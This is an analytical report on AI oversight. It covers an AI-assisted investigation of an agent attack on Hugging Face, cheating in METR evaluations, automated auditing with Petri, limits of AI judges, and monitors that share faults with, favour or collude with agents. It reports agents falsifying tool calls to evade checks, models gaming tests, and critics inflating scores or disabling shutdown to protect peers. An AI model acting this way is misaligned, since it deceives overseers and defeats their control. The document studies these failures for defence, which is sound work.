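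The most important restriction for a test of AI-assisted oversight may be that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and blocked research access to it (OpenAI, 2026). With access, the investigators could have changed one condition at a time. For instance, they could have told the model that nobody would check how it had obtained a flag, and seen whether it still tried to attack other companies. Without such experiments, they had to infer the model's motives from what it wrote, which meant relying on the analysis agents for the kind of judgement those agents were worst at.

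The short visits also increased this dependence on AI, since three people on site for six days have at most 18 working days between them. More time would have reduced the dependence only up to a point. Based on Albergotti's estimate of the transcripts' length, even a team of 30 would have needed more than a year to read them all once.

Investigators are also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the organisation had been struggling to hire enough researchers. She was speaking about METR's work in general, but if it cannot find enough people for its ordinary evaluations, it is unlikely to have dozens to send to the next incident.

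### Whether AI help is keeping up

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI output. He drew the pessimistic conclusion that agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what those agents do, even with help from more capable AI.

Wijk and colleagues, including Greenblatt, also say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims can be true, because AI can be indispensable to investigators and still fall further behind the amount of activity they need to understand. Suppose that each year, better AI doubles the amount of activity an investigator can understand, while the amount in a typical incident triples. After three years, the investigator can handle eight times as much, but incidents are 27 times as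 large, so someone who could once have understood a whole incident would understand only about 30% of one.

The investigation supports the first half of Greenblatt's argument better than the second. It shows that an incident can be very hard to understand even with the help of AI agents about as capable as the ones that caused it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main attacking model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis. But one incident cannot show how quickly such incidents are becoming harder to understand, or how quickly AI agents are becoming more helpful in investigating them. The investigators also improvised their methods under severe time pressure, and got somewhat better results when they changed their instructions to the analysis agents. Some of the difficulty may disappear once investigators have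 standard tools and developers keep better records.

There is still good reason to think Greenblatt could be right about the trend. An agent that attacks a server quickly finds out whether the attack worked, and developers can train models on tasks with such clear results. An agent that explains why 700 others joined an attack gets no similar signal, and neither does a developer who wants to train it to give better explanations. METR had already found in its May 2026 risk report that agents had worse judgement than human experts. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes.

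Greenblatt also lists four things that made this incident easier to investigate than future ones may be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in natural language. Future models may do nearly all of their reasoning in internal computations that people cannot read.
- The incident was small compared with what he expects later, such as misbehaviour by teams of agents that run entire companies.
- The agents were not generally much more capable than people, although they may have been better at a few narrow tasks.
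- The investigators had no strong reason to think that their analysis agents would try to sabotage the investigation.

The advantage of readable reasoning may already be shrinking, given what OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Larger incidents would probably be harder to reconstruct even if every agent's reasoning stayed as readable as it was here. A single analysis agent can read only a tiny part of the record, so it has to depend on subagents' summaries. Greenblatt suspects that AI models have trouble getting informative work out of their subagents. Ten times as many attackers would mean more layers of summary between the transcripts and the final report, and each layer could omit the detail that explains what happened.

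The fourth advantage differs from the others because better tools and more computing would not replace it. If analysis agents were willing to sabotage an investigation, giving them more transcripts and higher limits would mostly produce more analysis that the investigators could not trust.

Researchers could test part of Greenblatt's claim by giving the same transcripts to newer models. They already know about the falsified tool calls, the coordinating agent and the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, so they could measure how quickly new analysis agents find these without hints. The models must not have seen the published report in training. Comparing successive generations of models would show how fast AI help with analysis is improving, but not whether it is improving as fast as incidents are getting harder to understand.

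## AI graders in evaluations, and how the graders are checked

Evaluations should be easier to judge than real incidents, because evaluators choose the task and can define success in advance. But a long agent task usually needs two graders, and the second is often an AI model.

### Scoring a long task

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts customer records. The first grader is ordinary software that runs the program on hidden test cases and compares the output with the right answers. But an agent that found the hidden cases and copied the answers into its program would also pass, so a second grader reads the transcript to decide whether the agent cheated. Often this grader is a model, and people then check what it flags. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check of this kind, and some falsified tool calls to get past it.

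The result of an evaluation can depend on what is judged to be cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

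| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose that in ten runs on tasks of a certain length, an agent solves four honestly, cheats in four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators leave out the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two methods.

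METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as failure may make the horizon too short, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would make the horizon too long. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this conclusion on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

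METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents, because this suggests that worse tendencies would also be detected. This inference is reasonable for tendencies about as visible as cheating, but less so for tendencies a model has more reason to hide. METR also says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a release.

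### Agents that write the tests

Some tests, such as whether a model would disable a safeguard that got in its way, have no right answer that software can check. Researchers also can't write enough scenarios by hand to cover all the ways a model might misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which AI agents do most of the scenario writing and grading.

A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a description of a scenario in a few sentences. In one scenario, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators monitor the system's recommendations and shut down systems that prioritise expensive treatments. Another file lets the system turn off the monitoring, and the researcher wants to know whether it will.

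A model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's instructions, invents tools for it and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real hospital or file is involved. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.

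A judge model then reads the transcript and quotes the important passages, which makes it much less likely to invent details. Next, it scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher gets the scored transcripts with summaries and quotations, and reads the most interesting ones.

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target, and about 7,800 transcripts in all. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves, because they are averages over all the seeds, many of which don't try to elicit the behaviour being scored. Doubling the number of shutdown scenarios would probably raise a target's average score for self-preservation without any change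 in the target.

The auditor can also spoil a test, in which case the score is misleading even if the judge reads the transcript correctly. Anthropic wanted to see whether targets would report wrongdoing unprompted, but the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know. In those cases, the test measured whether the target followed instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time.

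Petri explores many behaviours at once. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a companion tool that measures how often and how severely a single behaviour occurs across automatically generated scenarios. They report that its results correlate strongly with their hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. Petri's third version integrates the two tools. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, so that people will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now offers over 170 ready-made seeds. But the change of owner doesn't make the auditor and judge neutral if the models in those roles still come from AI companies.

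### When a model suspects a test

These tests can be misleading if the target behaves differently because it suspects a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real and 1% of those it takes for tests, and it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests. The auditor will observe a rate of:

20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.8%

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its true rate in use is 10%, more than three times the observed rate. The observed rate would rise to 6.4% if the model recognised half as many tests.

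AI-written tests contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real chatbot users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. In one scenario, the messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as too old to be live.

Designers can remove clues like these, but some are part of what they want to test. For example, a scenario that tests whether an AI would resist shutdown has to give it a chance to resist. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. This figure counts only cases in which the target wrote that it suspected a test, so it misses any suspicion the target didn't write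 down.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less prominent and some models had missed them, rather than because their behaviour had improved.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that doesn't depend on what the target writes. A judge model sees a test transcript next to one from real use and decides which is real. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks the test, so a judge that only guessed would produce a rate of 50%. In tests of reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about shutdown,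 the rate was near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting that scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in the more realistic tests. This is mildly reassuring about that model, but the judge still recognised about two thirds of the tests as tests, so a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could have behaved well in most of them.

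Models also misclassify real use as testing. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as evaluations, and it was especially likely to flag real conversations involving harmful requests as possible tests. A model that behaves better when it classifies a situation as a possible test might therefore also behave better in some real situations, and its test results would then be less misleading about those situations.

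It is also hard to rank tests by realism. *Petri*'s third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside real coding-agent software. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares Dish with standard Petri on benign coding tasks. Judges rated Dish more realistic in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But when they compared each with real use, they mistook Dish for real use 13.6% of the time and standard Petri 15.8% of the time. A developer who looked at only one of these comparisons could draw the wrong conclusion about whether Dish had made the tests more realistic.

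UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for its report on oversight, and they disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour, provide meaningful evidence. Good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Bad behaviour is more informative, but it can also mislead. In Petri's tests, some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the scenario made clear this was harmless. Anthropic suspects the models were playing a part in what they took to be a story.

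### Human labels, planted faults and agreement

The most direct way to get ground truth for checking a grader is to ask people, as METR did for MALT. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper about training models to train other models, describes a check in which people reviewed 400 randomly chosen annotations of decisions and accepted most of them. The paper acknowledges that this check could not show how many decisions the annotation process had missed, because the sample contained only decisions the process had identified.

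Agreement between reviewers can also look better than it is when most cases get the same verdict. If two reviewers each accept 95% of cases at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. A statistic called Cohen's κ (kappa), which *RSI-Prime* also reports, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If these reviewers agree on 92% of cases, κ is only about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

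The labels used to check a grader sometimes come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. On those 39 cases, a grader that agrees with the "ground truth" is agreeing with another model. The paper discloses this, but someone who saw only the agreement figure would not know.

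People's labels also become less reliable as the work gets harder. If experts label 90% of cases correctly, a perfect grader will seem to be wrong on the other 10%, and a grader that copies the experts' mistakes will seem perfect. Alignment research often has no clear correct answers, as Transformer points out. The researchers it interviewed knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do such research independently.

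Testing graders on planted faults partly solves this problem, because inserting a fault is often easier than finding one. For example, someone can remove a necessary condition from a long, correct proof and know that the proof no longer works, even if hardly anyone else would notice. People can therefore test a grader on faults they could not have found themselves. But they need to know that the original was correct, and they can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. A grader that detects every missing condition might still miss an error that only a much more capable agent would make.

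Evaluators who have neither labels nor planted cases can ask several graders and see whether they agree. This is strong evidence only if the graders' errors are independent. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a shared tendency to err reduces the value of agreement. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation of *r*, the graders are worth about this many independent ones:

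*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten graders with a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies this effect with ten graders built from five small models, focusing mainly on position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Its methods for choosing and filtering graders need about 100 trusted labels, so a panel of graders still needs some ground truth from another source. According to the paper, its estimates may not apply to very different graders or tasks.

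A judge can score consistently and still be wrong every time. When Anthropic had one judge score the same Petri transcripts twice, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Comparing different judges was more useful because it exposed a possible bias. GPT-5 rated three of OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to theirs.

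### How much labelling an AI judge can save

Evaluators could correct a judge's scores for its mistakes, as the Rogan-Gladen formula does for a monitor's flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. If this works, evaluators could use a few expensive human labels and many cheap AI verdicts instead of a large number of human labels.

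Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

In the basic method, the judge first scores a very large number of answers, which gives a precise but possibly biased average. People then label a small random sample of answers that the judge has also scored, and the evaluators use the differences to estimate the bias:

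estimate = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score) in the labelled sample

A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight if they correlate weakly with the true scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better under their assumptions. Even with unlimited judge scores, the share of labels needed is at least 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades.

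The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. "Unbiased" means that the estimate is correct on average. For judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no, the paper proves a similar limit, but only for the method described above.

Here is an example in which a judge scores 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time:

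| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 840 | 60 |
| 100 wrong answers | 40 | 60 |

The judge's verdict is correct for 840 + 60 = 900 answers, so the judge is also right 90% of the time. Its uncorrected score for the model would be 88%. Since ρ² is about 0.24, using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 24%. To measure the model's score to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 864 answers without the judge. With the judge, they would still have to label about 655, even if it scored a million others.

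The judge helps so little because half of its 120 rejections are wrong. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of the judge's rejections will be wrong. The best possible judge with 90% accuracy would reject all 100 wrong answers, but it would also reject 100 right ones by mistake. Even with this judge, people would have to label about 480 answers.

How often an AI judge agrees with people is a poor guide to whether its scores are right, though developers often use it to justify their judges. With 90% agreement, a judge's average score can be up to ten points too high or too low, and the error can differ from one model to the next. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the judge may rank them wrongly. If a stronger model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. In the extreme case,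 the judge ranks models that are better than itself in exactly the wrong order.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving was below half, and often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one on MMLU.

When misbehaviour is rare, the limit can apply even if the monitor is far more capable than the agent. If an agent behaves acceptably in 99.9% of its runs, the limit applies unless the monitor classifies more than 99.9% of them correctly, which requires more than half of its flags to be correct. A monitor whose flags are mostly false therefore can't halve the number of random transcripts that people must label to estimate how common misbehaviour is. People can label far fewer transcripts if they check only a sample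 of the flags, estimate how many flags are correct, and divide that number by the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaviour it flags), but this works only if the recall is already known.

The limit is less strict when the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. A judge can be more accurate without being a more capable model if it has better information, such as an answer key, or if the task is easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks, whereas an ordinary AI judge works only from the material it receives. As with the flight reservation, an agent that checks the outcome itself may well judge it more accurately than a stronger model that only reads the transcript. It would have less of an advantage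 in deciding whether an agent cheated, since that can require understanding the task as well as the agent did, and the agent may have hidden the evidence.

Evaluators might reduce labelling further by choosing which answers to label, though the paper's experiments with one such method suggest that this rarely makes a large difference for the strongest models. The theorem concerns the estimate of an average score, so a judge that does little to reduce labelling can still be good at finding individual transcripts for people to read. The theorem also assumes that somebody can supply correct labels, so halving the number of labels would not solve the problem for work that people can't judge reliably.

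## When monitors share the faults of the agents they watch

A monitor can miss an agent's misbehaviour because it has the same faults as the agent. Suppose a coding agent can't download a file because a security certificate has expired, so it switches off certificate checks for the whole project. The monitor reads the command but doesn't flag it. This may be a shared blind spot, where neither the agent nor the monitor recognises that the change is dangerous. It may be favour, where the monitor can recognise that such changes are dangerous but is lenient towards work that resembles its own. Or it may be collusion, where the monitor recognises the danger but stays silent to protect the agent.

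Researchers can partly tell these causes apart by showing the monitor the same action under different conditions:

| Cause of the miss | If the action seems to be an unrelated model's work | If the monitor expects people to check its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Monitor misses it | Monitor misses it |
| Favour | Monitor flags it | Monitor probably misses it |
| Collusion | Monitor flags it, unless it protects other models too | Monitor flags it |

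The table assumes that the monitor believes what researchers tell it. A colluding monitor that notices a certain fault but never reports it, under any conditions, would appear to have a blind spot.

### Models often make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared blind spots by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face's (349 models). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

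Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more than developer on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about five points more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

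*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. It measured similarity with CAPA, which, like Cohen's κ, corrects for agreement expected by chance. For CAPA, this is the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. It used only multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish why the trend occurs.

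More recent models also share many errors when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Other pairs of models can be much less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

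Monitors and agents might be especially likely to share errors on unfamiliar cases, which would make monitors less reliable at catching new kinds of misbehaviour. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that the correlation between six models' forecasting errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on events after their training data ended. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But forecasting errors are a poor guide to shared blind spots, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters will be wrong together, even if they have no fault in common.

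The most relevant evidence comes from models doing actual monitoring. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 openly available models look for backdoors deliberately hidden in code. Better monitors agreed with each other more. Jha split this agreement into a part that arises because some backdoors are easier for every monitor to find and a remainder that reflects errors two monitors share. Only the first part rose with skill. This suggests that good monitors agree largely because they find the same real backdoors, which is more encouraging than the results on exam questions. However, the method treats a backdoor that every monitor misses as a hard case, not a shared error, so it can't rule out a blind spot they all share.

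### How much a second monitor helps

If two monitors each miss a share *m* of misbehaviour, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of an agent's bad actions. If their misses are independent, 4% of bad actions get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the share rises to 4% + 0.6 × 16% = 13.6%. Out of 1,000 bad actions, the first monitor misses 200. An independent second monitor would catch 160 of those, but the correlated one would catch only 64.

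Adding more monitors can't help with cases that are invisible to all of them. Suppose 5% of bad actions are invisible in this way, and the monitors' other misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so it misses about 15.8% of the visible cases. If any monitor can raise the alarm, the share that *k* monitors all miss is:

5% + 95% × 0.158ᵏ

| Number of monitors | All miss, if every miss is independent | All miss, if 5% of cases are invisible |
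|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

In this example, the correlation between any two monitors' misses is only 0.21. The same correlation could arise with no invisible cases if bad actions ranged gradually from easy to hard, so an operator can't work out the floor from the average correlation. Finding the floor requires counting the cases that every monitor misses. Because no monitor flags those cases, counting them takes planted faults or some other source of ground truth.

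In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with over 99.9% if they had been independent.

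The 5.1% floor may overestimate the judges' blind spots because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and those people disagreed on many of the questions.

### Monitors that go easy on their own work

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge was enough to avoid such bias, with nine judges and 39 other models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though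 the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Favouritism could explain this result, but so could shared mistakes. The judges had no answer key, so a judge that makes a mistake would accept the same mistake from any other model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same developer. To show that a judge is biased, researchers need to keep the work the same and change only its apparent author.

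In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate an action either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own work. In a fresh conversation, a monitor separated working software patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the monitor rated a patch it had written one turn earlier, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Its ratings became more generous mainly for faulty patches, the ones it most needs to catch.

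In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code if the patch appeared as their own action. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

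The monitor's bias came mostly from the structure of the conversation, and telling the monitor that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. With patches by another model, the monitor's AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

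Developers can avoid this bias fairly easily by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computing than a follow-up question, which can reuse what the model has already processed. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

It is also unclear whether a monitor favours other models from its own company after accounting for mistakes the models share. Hall and Thompson call this an open question and are beginning to study it. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the Hugging Face attackers' viewpoint would be evidence of such a bias only if another company's model read the same transcripts and did not adopt that viewpoint.

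### Evidence on collusion

AI agents have helped each other do things they were not supposed to do, most clearly in the Hugging Face attack. But the agents in that attack were working on similar tasks and had something to gain from cooperating, whereas a monitor's task is to report what it finds, so their cooperation does not show that a monitor would cover for an agent.

Experiments on cooperation between agents have the same limitation. *Colosseum* (2026) studied groups of agents that were supposed to work together for everyone's benefit. When researchers told some agents to put their own coalition first, the coalition gained an advantage in 79% of the models tested. When researchers gave two agents a secret channel but no such instruction, the figure was 58%. These percentages fit 15 and 11 out of 19 models, and chance alone would produce an advantage in about half of the models. The 58%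 result is therefore weak evidence even of collusion between working agents.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents. The researchers gave teams of three agents coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In some teams, a fourth agent controlled by the researchers announced that it had cheated. In those teams, 66.2% of the other agents cheated, only slightly more than the 62.9% that cheated when the fourth agent was silent.

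The experiment also suggests how an agent's excuses might spread to a monitor. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal if the teammate had told them that everyone cheats when the tests are broken, compared with 3.4% if the teammate had said nothing. A monitor reads many such excuses, but it has less reason to adopt them than an agent that has just cheated.

The best evidence that a monitor might cover for an agent comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. In some of its scenarios, a "critic" model graded another AI agent's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's shutdown. Nobody told the critic to protect the agent, but it learned about their past cooperation from a file or a summary. All eight models tested protected the other agent in some scenarios, at rates of up to 99%, for instance by inflating its score or disabling the shutdown mechanism.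 According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a critic sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when it thought they were not. This is how a colluding monitor would be expected to behave, but the agent under review did not have to do anything.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments on five of the models. It confirmed that critics protect their peers, and do so more after good cooperation, but it did not reproduce the original rates. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. In a further test on four models, critics protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI agent facing shutdown. The behaviour may therefore come from a general reluctance to harm colleagues rather than a special loyalty to other AI systems. A misleading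 grade is just as harmful either way, but a general reluctance is easier to guard against, because operators can avoid telling a monitor what will happen to the agent or how well the two have worked together.

The critics were also covering up poor work, not an attack or sabotage, and the scenarios gave them a strong reason to do it. None of these studies observed a monitor in ordinary use deliberately hiding an agent's misconduct. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful cover-up would leave little to observe, and collusion is hard to identify even in the lab. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers meant to detect collusion from a model's internal activity. Probes seem to work very well in existing tests, but mostly because they detect the researchers' instruction to collude. Detecting collusion that arises without instructions is left to future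 research.

A monitor's leniency towards its own work is not strong evidence of collusion. Khullar and colleagues note that their models behaved somewhat like colluding ones but were very unlikely to be scheming. If a monitor rarely flags copies of itself, the operator should therefore check whether a fresh conversation fixes the problem before concluding that the monitor is protecting them.

### Choosing a more independent monitor

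Using a monitor from another developer seems to reduce shared blind spots less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Jha found that a partner descended from a different original model detected backdoors no better than an equally skilled partner from the same lineage. The result was more favourable in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the errors of AI judges checking labels for online shopping had a correlation of 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them. Developers therefore have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the kind of work they want to monitor.

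Using another developer's model as the monitor may do more to prevent favouritism, since the bias Khullar and colleagues found was strongest when a model rated its own output. It is unknown whether this would prevent collusion. If models protect people and other AI agents alike, using a monitor from a different company may make little difference.

Retraining the same model from a different random starting point adds very little independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges trained this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only about a tenth of an independent judge.

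Weaker models are more independent of leading ones, but they also make more mistakes. In the same paper, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet on one dataset, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, which was about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

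Whether a weak but independent monitor is worth adding depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. Suppose a good monitor misses 10% of bad actions, and either monitor can raise the alarm. A second monitor that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 8% unflagged:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08

If one monitor misses 10% of bad actions and a second misses 80%, both will miss the same action 8% of the time if their misses are independent (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). But their false alarms will probably be independent too. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of good actions, together they flag almost 10% when their errors are independent and only 5% when their errors are identical.

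Jha limited the false alarms by averaging the monitors' scores and looking only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Under that limit, the monitors' individual skill mattered most. The better the monitors were, the less a panel improved on its best member, and no method of choosing monitors for low correlation did better than using the single best one. Kohli's panel, which decided by majority vote, also did no better than its best judge, though the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. An operator with a fixed budget for checking flags should therefore usually look for a better monitor first, then add a second if tests show that it catches cases the first one misses.

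Giving monitors different information can help them catch misconduct that they would miss if they all read the same transcript. For example, if an agent has falsified its transcript, a monitor that reads the network log could still notice contact with a server that the transcript never mentions. In the earlier example, if the log showed the misconduct in half of the invisible cases, the floor would drop from 5% to 2.5%. This works only if the agent can't also alter the log.

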